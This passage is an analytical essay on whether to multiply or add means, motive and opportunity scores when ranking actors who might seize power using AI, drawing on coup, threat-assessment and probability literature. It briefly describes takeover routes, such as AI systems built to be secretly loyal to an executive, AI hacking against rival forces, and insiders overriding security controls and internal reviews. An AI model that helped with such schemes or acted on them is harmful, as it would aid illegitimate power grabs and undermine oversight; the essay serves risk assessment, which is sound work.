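# Multiplying or Trading Off Means, Motive and Opportunity When Ranking Who Might Seize Power with AI

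## What is being ranked and how the three factors are scored

AI-enabled concentration of power means that one person or a small group uses artificial intelligence to gain and keep control over a state, an economy or a whole society. To decide which actors to watch most closely, researchers who study this risk often score each actor's means, motive and opportunity. A combination rule is the formula that turns these three scores into a single score for ranking, and the choice of rule can decide who comes first. If the analyst multiplies the scores, an actor with almost no motive ranks near the bottom, but if the analyst adds them, enormous means can put the same actor first.

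*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist, an idea borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber. The paper calls AI-driven power concentration extreme when AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much language models help users who want to shift power, cites the same three conditions.

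Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), name three kinds of actor as most likely to stage a coup with AI: leaders of frontier AI projects (the ones building the most advanced systems), heads of state, and military officials. They argue that coups have always needed many willing people, and that AI systems could replace those people. A head of state might push for military systems that put presidential orders first. A chief executive might have AI systems built to be secretly loyal to them, then sell those systems to the army. They think such coups could happen in established democracies too, once AI surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

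Other writers group the possible actors differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on the governance of AI that companies use internally, sorts possible coup-makers by their access to the system: the AI itself, people with privileged access, and people with rogue access. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as actors who might secretly tamper with AI models. A lab's chief executive has privileged access in the first list and is an insider in the second.

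Each entry in the ranking has to be either an office or a person. Means mostly come with the office; a new president, for example, takes command of the army. Motive belongs to the person, so it can change when an election or a board vote puts someone new in the post. An analyst who ranks offices therefore has to score motive for whoever might plausibly hold the post during the period covered, and should state whether the score describes the typical holder or the worst one.

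### Three headings borrowed from detectives

Means are what an actor could use to take and hold power, including money, force, loyal staff and control of AI systems. Motive is how strongly the actor wants such power, given what it would gain by succeeding and lose by failing. Opportunity is how far circumstances, mainly law, oversight, rivals and timing, leave the actor an opening.

Banerjee and Aarne's profiles have a separate column for "consequences if caught", which lists diplomatic damage and perhaps sanctions for a state, and criminal prosecution for an insider. That column belongs with motive under the clause about failing in the definitions above, because the prospect of prison makes an attempt less attractive. Some of what Banerjee and Aarne write about senior executives belongs with opportunity. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business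 need, and influence the internal reviews that might catch them.

Detectives apply means, motive and opportunity to a crime that has already happened. Someone committed it, and that person must have had all three at the time. Detectives can therefore rule out a suspect who was in another city, however strong their motive.

Unlike a crime under investigation, a seizure of power may never happen, and nobody in the ranking need be guilty of anything. An alibi clears a suspect permanently, but someone who has no opportunity to seize power this year may have one next year. Even the motive may not exist yet, as Forethought suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only once they have a clear opportunity. And a detective needs only to compare the suspects with one another, while someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs to know whether the top-ranked actor is at all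 likely to act.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that standard cybersecurity frameworks describe attackers' observed behaviour. Developers who release a model for anyone to download cannot recall it, so they need to profile attackers in advance. Zhang proposes six attributes for this purpose: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. All six concern what an attacker is able to do, which suits Zhang's aim of designing tests of what a given attacker could achieve with a model. An analyst who used the list to rank possible coup-makers would have a detailed score for means but none for motive or opportunity.

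An informal scheme for ranking "malevolent actors", meaning people or groups with dangerous aims who might get control of highly capable AI, comes closer to the triad. It uses preferences, willingness to act on them, and resources. Resources are means, and willingness is a large part of motive. Preferences are harder to place because the scheme grades them by how much closer the world would come to catastrophe if the actor got its way, which measures harm as much as desire. Opportunity is not a separate factor, and a small group infiltrating an AI lab counts as a sudden gain in resources. Ranking actors on the three factors is expected to give a preliminary picture of who is dangerous, but the scheme has no rule for combining them, so a penniless doomsday cult could rank above or below a rich government with mildly worrying aims.

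Later work on AI risk does state rules for combining the factors, but the rules conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) multiplies the factors, first defining threat as intent times capability. The political scientist J. David Singer published that formula in 1958, and Vandepeer's *Rethinking Threat* (2011) traces it through five decades of intelligence analysis. *Converging Risks* then defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, where vulnerability roughly corresponds to opportunity. The Federation calls the risk formula a heuristic and warns against taking it literally, partly because the factors change together as attackers adapt and weak points shift in response to defenders.

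Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, add factor scores instead of multiplying them. They scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, giving each a total out of 100: up to 35 points for threat, 35 for vulnerability and 30 for impact. Intent shares the 35 threat points with technical skill and other signals, so motive alone has a limited effect on the total. They chose addition because an inexperienced user playing with a coding agent might accidentally produce a working, self-spreading exploit. Multiplication would score that case zero for lack of intent, even though a defender would want to know about it. Guru and colleagues accept that, as a result of this choice, their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

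Neither rule was made for ranking people who might take over a country, but the disagreement is still instructive because much of it comes from different purposes for the score.

### Attempt, success or harm

Before choosing a formula, then, the analyst has to settle what the final score measures. It could be the chance that an actor tries to seize or entrench power within a stated period. It could be the chance that the actor tries and succeeds. Or it could be expected harm:

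expected harm = probability of attempt × probability of success, given an attempt × harm if it succeeds

Ranking actors by their chance of attempting a seizure, their chance of succeeding, or the expected harm can produce different orders, even when the estimates for each actor stay the same. In an invented example covering the next ten years, a reckless actor has a 10% chance of making an attempt and a 5% chance of succeeding if it does. A careful actor has a 2% chance of making an attempt and a 40% chance of succeeding if it does. The reckless actor is more likely to make an attempt, but the careful one is more likely to seize power, at 0.8% against 0.5%. If the reckless actor would do twice as much damage once in power, 100 units against 50, it ranks first on expected harm, at 0.5 units against 0.4.

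Banerjee and Aarne judge terrorist organisations moderately likely to attempt an attack on the integrity of an AI system, but less likely than a nation-state to succeed. They rate insiders moderately likely as well, and explain that the threat of prosecution deters them while their legitimate access helps those who go ahead. The two groups would look much more alike if the assessment did not separate trying from succeeding.

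*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a template for estimating expected harm. It combines the yearly rate of attacks per actor, the chance of success for each tactic the attack requires, and the damage from each successful attack. It then uses simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty about each number through to the total. Because a lasting seizure of power is closer to a one-off than to a recurring attack, a probability over a fixed period fits it better than a yearly rate.

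The ranking also needs a definition of success. *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, observes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. Seizing one institution might therefore fall far short of full concentration of power. The article also describes two routes that involve no coup. An actor might grow rich enough to influence or bypass existing institutions, or most people might lose the ability to understand what is going on and coordinate in their own interests. Someone on one of these routes may never do anything that looks like an attempt to seize power. An analyst who defines success as a coup will correctly give that person a low score, but the score may be useless for judging who could end up in power.

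The outcome also affects how the factors should count. Means directly affect who will succeed, but they affect who will try mostly through the actor's own estimate of the odds, which may be delusional.

### When strength makes up for weakness

Suppose two actors each have a score from 1 to 5 on means, motive and opportunity. Actor A, with (5, 5, 1), has overwhelming means, a very strong desire for power and almost no opportunity, perhaps because the courts and rival forces are all on their guard. Actor B, with (2, 3, 4), has modest means, a middling motive and a good opportunity.

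Under a compensatory rule, a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. The simplest such rule adds the scores, with or without weights, and an unweighted sum puts A ahead by 11 to 9. A non-compensatory rule does not let high scores offset a low one. One such rule uses only each actor's lowest score, which puts B ahead by 2 to 1.

Multiplication acts as a veto but also lets factors compensate for each other. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so a single factor can rule an actor out whatever the others are. Above zero, doubling one score exactly offsets halving another. Here the products are 25 for A and 24 for B, so A ranks narrowly ahead despite having the lowest opportunity score available. That is odd for a rule that people choose because it penalizes missing factors, and it happens because the lowest score on this scale is above zero, so the veto never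 applies.

### What arithmetic the scores can bear

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order. A hotel with four stars ranks above one with two, but the gap between two and three stars may differ from the gap between three and four. An analyst can compare ordinal scores and find their median, but can't meaningfully add or multiply them. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so differences and averages make sense, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Money, quantities of computer chips and probabilities are all on ratio scales, so it makes sense to multiply them or to describe one amount as twice another.

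Most judgements on a 1 to 5 scale are ordinal, at least for motive. Relabelling the scale to run from 0 to 4 therefore changes the numerals but no belief about either actor. A now has (4, 4, 0) and B has (1, 2, 3). A's product drops from 25 to 0 and B's from 24 to 6, so A goes from narrowly ahead to eliminated.

| Rule | Scale | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 to 5 | 25 | 24 | A |
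| Product | 0 to 4 | 0 | 6 | B |
| Sum | 1 to 5 | 11 | 9 | A |
| Sum | 0 to 4 | 8 | 6 | A |
| Lowest factor | 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Lowest factor | 0 to 4 | 0 | 1 | B |

Subtracting one from every score lowers each actor's total by three, so the ranking by sum stays the same. Other relabelings can change it. Any five rising numbers preserve the order of an ordinal scale, so the analyst could replace 1 to 5 with 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A then totals 21 and B totals 24, so the ranking by sum changes too. The lowest-factor rule gives the same answer under all three sets of labels, but it assumes that a 2 on motive and a 2 on means represent the same degree of weakness.

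Adding the three factors requires a scale with equal steps for each and an agreed rate for trading one factor off against another. Multiplying them requires a true zero on each scale, but each factor can keep its own unit. For example, converting one factor from dollars to euros multiplies every actor's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change.

People do multiply labels in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' published safety policies, quotes one developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for its likelihood, its severity and how easy it is to observe. The maximum of 64 suggests that each rating runs from 1 to 4, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If so, a hazard with the lowest likelihood can still score 16, a quarter of the maximum, and no hazard can score zero. The evaluators gave the developer 0%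 on how precisely it defines its method, because they could not tell how it arrived at the three ratings.

Multiplying would work even worse with the scheme for malevolent actors, which sorts preferences into order 0, order 1, and order 2 or above. Order 0 is the most dangerous and covers wishes, such as human extinction, that would be catastrophic if they came true. Multiplying these labels would therefore give a doomsday cult a score of zero, though the scheme never suggests doing so.

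An analyst who wants to multiply should therefore define the bottom of each scale as a real condition. A zero for opportunity, for example, could mean that the actor has no way of acting during the period, regardless of its means and motive. Estimating probabilities instead of giving marks from 1 to 5 is probably better still, because a probability of zero already has a meaning. The estimates will be rough, but other people can at least dispute them.

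### Means with and without a ceiling

Scales with a true zero can still differ in whether they have a maximum. If an analyst scores means as the probability that an attempt with these resources would work, the score cannot exceed 1. If the analyst instead measures means in money, computing power or numbers of AI workers, there is no upper limit. Forethought thinks that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI system as efficient as the human brain, so the differences between actors could be enormous.

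Suppose one actor commands a billion AI copies and has a motive score of 0.01, while another commands a million and has a motive score of 0.9. Their opportunity is the same. Multiplying copies by motive gives the first actor 10 million and the second 900,000, so the first scores about 11 times higher even though it barely wants power. Now suppose means is scored as a chance of success instead, at 0.99 for the first actor and 0.3 for the second. The products are then 0.0099 and 0.27, and the second actor scores about 27 times higher. Both calculations multiply, and both use scales with a true zero. The near-zero motive matters more in the second because a chance of success cannot exceed 1, which limits how much greater means can make up for it.

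The bounded scale seems better for ranking actors by their chance of success, because extra force adds little to the odds beyond some point, while a raw count of battalions or chips keeps rising. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If actors are ranked by expected harm instead, the raw count belongs in the harm term, since an actor with a billion AI workers could presumably do more damage after winning than one with a million.

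Market shares fall in between. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A share cannot exceed 100%, but it is not a probability, so holding a third of the world's computing power does not give a company a one-in-three chance of overthrowing a government.

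### Counting the same fact twice

Access to a powerful model can count as means, because an actor can use it, and as opportunity, because others lack it. Banerjee and Aarne's table of threat actors lists it in two places. For insiders, "legitimate access" appears under technical capability, and direct internal access to training infrastructure and data appears under access vectors. This causes no error in the table, because they do not compute a total, but it would distort a formula. If access raises a score from 2 to 4, counting it once doubles the actor's product. Counting it under both means and opportunity quadruples the product, and the actors who gain most are those whose whole case rests on access. A sum is distorted less, because double counting adds four points instead of two.

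This is a scoring error. It differs from the case where an actor uses its means to create an opening, which is a real effect that an analyst would want to record. An analyst can avoid the error by asking whether a fact describes what the actor could do or who could stop it. For example, a chief executive's ability to run a model with its safeguards off goes under means, and the absence of any outsider who reads the logs goes under opportunity.

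## Multiplying the factors

Singer's formula of 1958 was about how governments come to feel threatened. In full it reads:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the practice of multiplying capability by intent to an argument about Cold War disarmament. When the two are multiplied, removing either one brings the perceived threat to zero. Singer wanted to remove the capability by handing weapons over to the United Nations rather than dismantling them. Greenhough points out that the intent disappeared instead, when the Soviet Union fell.

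Forty years later, Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence, left out the word "perception" and defined the threat itself as capabilities multiplied by intentions. Writing in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters* (1998), he stated the veto plainly: "if either one is zero, the threat is zero".

Vandepeer finds the idea in use well before Singer wrote it down. A 1936 book on combat intelligence weighed an enemy's capabilities against its intentions, and the US National Security Act of 1947 names both in its definition of foreign intelligence. Vandepeer does not think that analysts ever did the multiplication. Two American monographs from 2001 that Vandepeer quotes suggest the same. Melissa Applegate described the traditional measure of threat as capability plus intent, while Antulio Echevarria described the traditional notion as capabilities times intentions. Adding and multiplying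 give different answers, which analysts would presumably have noticed if they had been putting numbers into the formula.

Later writers added factors. Williams (2009), in *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, treats threat as the product of an adversary's capability, its intent and its authority to strike a particular target in a particular way. The main example is al-Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction, but authority matters in coups too. A general may have tanks and ambition but be unable to give orders that junior officers regard as legitimate. Means already includes loyal staff, so an analyst who added authority as a fourth factor would first have to take loyal staff out of means to avoid counting them twice.

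### High scores and no warning

Vandepeer tests the formula against three attacks: September 2001 in the United States, Bali in 2002 and London in 2005. American agencies had warned repeatedly that al-Qaeda had both the capability and the intention to attack Americans, and Australian agencies had said much the same about terrorists based in Indonesia. Both factors were high, but the attacks still came as a surprise because a high score for an organisation did not help predict which members would act, where or when. Sixteen of the nineteen September 2001 hijackers had no known link to al-Qaeda. Capability and intent also leave out facts about the target. After Bali, an Australian Senate committee concluded that the agencies should have assessed the island specifically, because so many Westerners gathered in its hotels and nightclubs.

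The failure in London was different because nobody knew that the group existed, so nobody had scored it. Its four members made bombs from materials that anyone could buy. The security service MI5 had come across two of them, but only at the edge of another investigation. Vandepeer concludes that the formula is too simple for non-state groups, partly because analysts must already know who the actors are to use it.

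That objection is much weaker when the actors are presidents, generals and chief executives, because their names are public. It would still apply to a handful of engineers with access to a leading AI system. Vandepeer also points out that actors may not know their own intentions, which applies to everyone in the ranking. On 21 July 2005, two weeks after the London bombings, five men set out to repeat them, and one reportedly dumped his bomb in a bin and walked away. An analyst who knew about the plot would have given that man a very high score for motive the day before.

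Vandepeer also cites Glen Segell, who lists events that analysts studying capability and intent failed to predict, including the many coups and revolutions that followed decolonisation. Segell explains that there was no visible build-up of state forces and no political hierarchy whose intentions analysts could observe. This record is a reason for caution when applying the formula to coups.

### Necessary conditions with substitutes

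International relations theory gives a better argument for multiplying the factors than the history does. Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr argue in *Inquiry, Logic, and International Politics* (1989) that political action requires both opportunity and willingness. Willingness corresponds to motive, and their "opportunity" includes an actor's resources, so it covers both means and opportunity in the detective's triad. *Nabladot Analysis of Hybrid Theories in International Relations* (Cioffi-Revilla, 2022) applies the same logic to every international event, from alliances to peace. Each event needs several conditions to hold at once, so its probability depends on how many conditions there are and how likely each one is.

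If the conditions are necessary, more of one cannot make up for the lack of another, just as extra petrol does not help a car without wheels. This gives an analyst estimating the chance of a successful seizure a reason to multiply the factors that does not depend on Singer or on tradition.

The theory also includes what Most and Starr call substitutability, which softens the veto. In *International Relations Theory, Foreign Policy Substitutability, and "Nice" Laws* (1984), they argue that similar pressures can lead to different foreign policy acts at different times and places. Causes can also be substituted, since an actor can become able or willing to do something in more than one way. Cioffi-Revilla and Starr combined the two halves of the theory in a 1995 article, arguing that political action needs both opportunity and willingness, but that any one of several routes to each is enough.

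Suppose a factor has two routes, open with probabilities a and b. If the routes are independent, both are closed with probability (1−a)(1−b), so at least one is open with probability

1 − (1−a)(1−b)

Here is an invented example for the head of an AI company over ten years.

| Factor | One route | Another route | At least one open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Secretly loyal AI systems in the army: 0.2 | AI hacking strong enough to paralyse rival forces: 0.1 | 0.28 |
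| Motive | Wish to rule: 0.05 | Fear that a rival will get there first: 0.1 | 0.145 |
| Opportunity | No outsider checks the company: 0.3 | An emergency suspends the usual checks: 0.2 | 0.44 |

If we also treat the three factors as independent, the total is 0.28 × 0.145 × 0.44, or about 1.8%. Suppose a new law keeps the checks running during emergencies, which lowers opportunity from 0.44 to 0.3 and the total to about 1.2%. The law closes one route completely, but the total drops by only about a third. A factor reaches zero only when every route is closed, and an analyst usually can't show that by pointing to one good safeguard.

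Overlooked routes matter most when a factor looks low. If the analyst has missed a route with a probability of 0.1, including it raises a factor of 0.8 only to 0.82, which hardly changes the actor's total. But it raises a factor of 0.01 to 0.109, which makes the total nearly eleven times as large.

The formula for two routes also assumes that they open independently. In the example, opportunity would be 0.3 if emergencies happened only when outside checks had already lapsed, because the second route would add nothing, and 0.5 if the two never coincided. Assuming independence gives 0.44, so the assumption makes a modest difference with two routes. It could make a larger difference with six or seven routes that all depend on, say, the same weak parliament.

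### Deriving the product

An analyst can multiply the three factors even if they are not independent, because the chain rule of probability gives an exact product as long as the analyst defines each factor carefully.

Say that a seizure of power requires three things: an opening arises during the period, the actor makes an attempt, and the attempt succeeds. Write P(attempt | opening) for the probability of an attempt *given* an opening. By the definition of conditional probability,

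P(opening and attempt) = P(opening) × P(attempt | opening)

Applying the same definition again to bring in success gives

P(seizure) = P(opening) × P(attempt | opening) × P(success | opening and attempt)

The three terms on the right are usable versions of opportunity, motive and means. Opportunity is the chance that an opening arises, and it is the only term without a condition. Motive is the chance that the actor would use an opening if it had one. Means is the chance that an attempt under those conditions would work. An analyst can take the three in another order, but then the conditions change. Attempts made without an opening are hopeless, so they add to the probability of an attempt but not of a seizure.

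Analysts can easily forget that these probabilities are conditional, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose an opening has a 20% chance of arising and the actor never moves without one. Given an opening, the actor has a 25% chance of trying, and an attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding. The chance of a seizure is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 2%. But an analyst who asks "how likely is this person to try?" will put motive at 5%, the overall chance of an attempt (0.2 × 0.25). Multiplying 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 gives 0.4%, which is five times too low because it counts the lack of an opening twice, under both opportunity and motive.

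This mistake lowers an opportunist's score the most, because an opportunist would act only in rare circumstances but would then act readily. A zealot, who would try whatever the circumstances, has the same motive score with or without the condition. So the careless version ranks zealots above opportunists more often than it should. When the factors strengthen one another, the conditional figures can differ greatly from the unconditional ones.

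### The weakest factor as a ceiling

A seizure of power that needs an opening, an attempt and success cannot be more likely than the least likely of the three. If the chance that an actor tries is 0.05, its chance of trying and succeeding is at most 0.05, however large its army or data centres. This limit holds regardless of how the factors depend on one another. Multiplying the factors always gives a result within the limit, because multiplying by a number no greater than 1 never increases the product.

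If means, motive and opportunity each have an unconditional probability of 0.7, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on how they are related. It is 0.7 if they always occur together, 0.34 if they are independent, and 0.1 if they overlap as little as possible.

The ceiling also lets the analyst rank some actors without scoring every factor. If one actor's total is 0.03 and another actor scores 0.02 on one factor, the second actor ranks lower whatever its other two scores are.

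Below the ceiling, a change in one factor changes the total more when the other two are high. Raising motive by 0.1 adds 0.1 × means × opportunity to the total. That is 0.072 for an actor with means of 0.9 and opportunity of 0.8, which is 36 times the 0.002 for an actor with means of 0.1 and opportunity of 0.2. A new grievance therefore makes a head of government who already commands the army and faces weak courts much more dangerous, while it hardly matters in a retired colonel.

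Accuracy matters most for the lowest score, because an error of a given size changes the product most there. If an actor scores 0.9 for means, 0.8 for opportunity and 0.1 for motive, the product is 0.072. An error of 0.05 in means changes it by about 6%, while the same error in motive changes it by half. Motive is often both the lowest score and the hardest to judge. Stephen Burt, a Canadian defence intelligence official, told a parliamentary committee that intelligence analysts find intent much harder to judge than capabilities, which are more tangible. He gave the example of North Korea, which had talked openly about the weapons it wanted but not about what it would do with them.

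A factor on which all the actors score the same does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies every total by the same number. Something similar happened during the Cold War, when analysts regarded Soviet intentions as obvious and concentrated on capabilities, according to Brian Jenkins of the research organisation RAND, whom Vandepeer cites. In 2000 Bill Flynt argued that analysts should concentrate on intent instead, because military capabilities were spreading. When the factors are multiplied, both approaches can be right for their time, since the factor that varies most between actors, in proportional terms, affects the order most.

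### How much of a veto it is

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(total) = log(means) + log(motive) + log(opportunity)

Ranking actors by the product of their scores gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the scores' logarithms, because a higher product always has a higher logarithm. The multiplicative rule is therefore a compensatory rule on a logarithmic scale, where doubling one score offsets halving another. A very low score doesn't necessarily rule an actor out. For example, an actor with 0.9 each for means and opportunity but only 0.01 for motive has a total of 0.0081, and ranks just above an actor with 0.2 on all three, whose total is 0.0080.

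A score of zero is different because the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, so no finite score on the other factors can make up for a true zero. Betts's sentence is therefore mathematically correct, but it is less clear how often it applies. Cioffi-Revilla, in *Politics and Uncertainty*, maintains that political outcomes are never certain and never impossible. If this is true of a president's motive or a gap in the law, an analyst should almost never give a score of zero, and the strict veto almost never applies.

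In practice, a low score acts as a veto mostly because the other scores are capped. The table shows the highest total that an actor with a low motive score can reach with perfect means and opportunity, when every score is capped at 1. It also shows the score a rival needs on each of the three factors to match that total.

| Motive score | Best possible total | Rival's score on each factor for a tie |
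|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When scores are capped at 1, a score of 0.01 on one factor keeps an actor below any rival with at least 0.22 on everything. This is a strong handicap against serious candidates but makes no difference if all the rivals are weak. If means are measured without a cap, as in the earlier count of AI copies, a large enough value removes the handicap. Analysts who multiply scores to rule out actors with low motive should therefore state that the result depends on their choice of scale.

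### When a low score means nobody knows

Multiplication gives one low number a lot of influence, and that number may be low only because the analyst has found nothing. Vandepeer warns that a lack of visible hostile intent is not necessarily evidence that there is none, and cites the 2004 Madrid train bombings, where nobody spotted the intent to attack beforehand. The September 2001 hijackers dressed and behaved to avoid attention, and someone planning to take over a government has at least as much reason to be discreet.

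When people hide their ambition well, the absence of outward signs is only weak evidence that they have none. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten holders of some office would seize power given the chance. Of those who would, 20% show some outward sign of it, and of the others, 5% show a misleading sign. If an office-holder shows no sign, the probability that they would seize power falls from 10% to about 8.6%. An analyst who put it at 1% because "there is no evidence of ambition" would underestimate it by a factor of more than eight.

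Defenders of multiplication can reply that the problem is the score the analyst entered. An analyst who is unsure should enter the average of the possible values, weighted by their probability, instead of the most likely one. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident that an actor's motive is 0.01 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.5. The average is 0.059, almost six times the most likely value, and the total rises by the same multiple. This works as long as the doubt about motive is unrelated to the other factors.

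I think this reply succeeds, but it has a drawback. If the analyst knows almost nothing about anyone's motives, everyone gets roughly the same average motive score, and the ranking effectively depends only on means and opportunity. That may accurately reflect what the analyst knows, but most people who chose the rule because it takes motive seriously would not expect it. Multiplying the scores cannot supply information that the analyst lacks, so a near-zero score needs positive evidence.

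### Splitting a factor

Multiplying three factors of 0.7 gives 0.34, and multiplying five gives 0.17, so an analyst can halve an actor's score just by dividing the same story into more steps. *Disjunctive Arguments Can Be a Reverse Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this misleads people through the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages and slightly underrates each, and the audience accepts every number because moderate probabilities sound reasonable. The product is then far too small.

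The chain rule also solves this problem, because splitting a factor correctly leaves the total unchanged. If means is 0.7 and the analyst splits it into money and force, the two parts must multiply to 0.7, for instance 0.8 for money and 0.875 for force given the money. The second number is high because an actor who has found the money has already overcome much of the difficulty. The total falls to 0.17 only when the analyst gives each new part the same score the whole factor had.

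Carelessly splitting a factor can change the order of a ranking as well as the absolute probabilities. Suppose that actors A and B both score 0.5 for opportunity. A scores 0.9 for means and 0.3 for motive, for a total of 0.135. B scores 0.5 for means and 0.6 for motive, for a total of 0.15, and ranks higher. If the analyst then divides means into two headings and gives each the old score, means is in effect counted twice. The totals become 0.12 for A and 0.075 for B, so A now ranks higher. This can easily happen in rankings that involve AI, where an analyst might list compute, money, staff, model access and data as five separate items and leave motive as one.

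The opposite error, which gives the post its title, occurs within each factor. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 0.05, the chance that at least one is open is 40%. An analyst who rates each route at 0.1 will get 65%. A model with several routes within each of several factors can therefore contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

### How well people judge combinations

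Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, gives good reasons not to skip the arithmetic and simply ask experts how likely it is that a given actor has the means, the motive and the opportunity. A conjunction is an event that happens only if several others all happen. Fischhoff gave paid volunteers at the University of Oregon sets of three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked for the probability that all three arrows would land in the black. The true answers for the twelve sets were 0.125, 0.016 or 0.002. Some volunteers saw plain spinners, others imagined a $100 lottery played either all at once or one spinner at a time, and another group got only the numbers.

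The most lenient test was whether people kept their answer at or below the probability of the least likely spinner. Only 22.3% did so for all twelve sets, and fewer than half passed even when two slips were allowed, while 26.7% broke the rule on ten or more sets. Among the people who mostly obeyed it, the average answer for the 0.002 sets was still at least five times too high. Turning the task into a lottery, or replacing pictures with numbers, did not consistently change the size of the estimates.

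Stories probably make this worse. *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy* recalls the classic "Linda" experiment, in which many people thought a socially concerned woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Fischhoff lists the persuasiveness of coherent scenarios as one likely cause of overestimation. A detailed account of how a particular chief executive might take over a country is such a scenario, and adding details makes it more vivid even though each one makes it less probable.

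Fischhoff also found an error that bears on the veto. The same true probability can come from three equal spinners or from one with a very small sector and two with large ones. For instance, 0.125 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, but it is also roughly 0.25 × 0.59 × 0.84. People who mostly obeyed the rule gave the equal sets about twice the probability of the most uneven ones. They seem to have noticed the small sector and lowered their estimates for the whole set by more than multiplication justifies. An expert who ranks actors by feel might likewise rank a powerful head of state with little apparent ambition too low.

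People made the opposite mistake when Fischhoff asked for the chance that at least one of the twelve sets would come up all black. Every group's answer was too low to fit its own estimates for the separate sets. People relying on intuition are therefore likely to overestimate the chance of the three factors occurring together and to underestimate the number of ways each could come about.

These results favor writing the factors down and multiplying them over combining them in one's head. The volunteers judged single spinners fairly accurately and made most of their errors when combining them. But they could see each spinner's black sector, while an analyst judging a general's loyalty has nothing comparable to look at. Even with the sectors visible, the volunteers tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. If an analyst gives a factor an inflated near-zero score, multiplying will carry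 that error into the result.

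## Adding the factors, and rules between a sum and a product

Adding the scores limits the damage that one bad score can do. The weighted sum is

score = a × means + b × motive + c × opportunity

where the analyst picks the weights a, b and c. If the motive score is too high by 0.05, the total is too high by 0.05 × b, whether the actor is a president with an army or a retired colonel. Under multiplication, the same error would matter far more for the president.

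The weights are rates of exchange between factors. With a = 2 and b = 1, an actor who loses one point of means needs two more points of motive to keep the same total, whatever its starting scores. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calls this the trade-off of an index, meaning how much of one component must be given up for one more unit of another to keep the total unchanged. A factor's importance depends on its scale as well as its weight, though many people who set weights think the weights alone state importance. If an analyst starts scoring means out of 100 instead of 10 without changing the weights, means will count ten times as much.

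### Points for hackers

Software-security teams already add up skill, motive and opportunity. Under the Risk Rating Methodology of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on secure software, teams rate a group of attackers from 0 to 9 on those three factors and on the group's size. They rate the flaw the group might exploit on four more, such as how easy the flaw is to find and whether anyone would notice an attack. The likelihood score is the average of all eight. In OWASP's worked example, the scores are 5, 2, 7, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 2, which average 4.375, in the medium band from 3 up to 6.

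Motive has one eighth of the weight, so raising it from the lowest option, 1 (low or no reward), to the highest, 9 (high reward), adds one point to the average. In the worked example the likelihood would stay medium either way. This probably does little harm to a company with a public website, which can assume that somebody has a motive, but an analyst ranking named people can't assume that each of them has one. The size factor would transfer even less well. Anonymous internet users score 9 and developers score 2, so the few people who run an AI lab would get a low score for the size of their group, even though being few is no obstacle if AI systems do the work.

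OWASP lets users change the weights and suggests adjusting them until the results match ratings the business already accepts. Nobody has accepted ratings for future coups. An analyst could tune the weights to experts' overall impressions instead, but the formula would then mostly reproduce those impressions.

A scoring rule can also subtract points. In *Quantifying Threat Actor Assessments*, a presentation for the security-training organisation SANS, Piazza scores an attacker's intent from 1 to 5 and subtracts up to 2 points for whatever holds the attacker back, such as close diplomatic and economic ties with the United States. He also scores capability from 1 to 5 and subtracts up to 2 points if the attacker uses tools that anyone can get. An attacker with the strongest reason to hit a target (5) but good relations to protect (−2) gets the same intent score as one with a middling reason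 (3) and no such ties.

Piazza then plots intent against capability on a chart but does not combine them. Both scores can in theory fall to −1, so multiplying them would rank an attacker with two scores of −1 above one with scores of −1 and 5. Piazza also makes the capability score depend on what an attacker has already done, so that analysts don't simply imagine what they would do as villains. Someone with no record gets 1, for "not capable", and almost everyone in a ranking of people who might seize power with AI has no record.

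*Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) uses a matrix of eight threat levels instead of calculating a total. Each level has its own profile of commitment and resources, and an analyst assigns an attacker to the level it most resembles. The analyst doesn't have to choose explicit weights, but must still judge which differences matter when deciding which profile is closest.

### Why crude sums predict well

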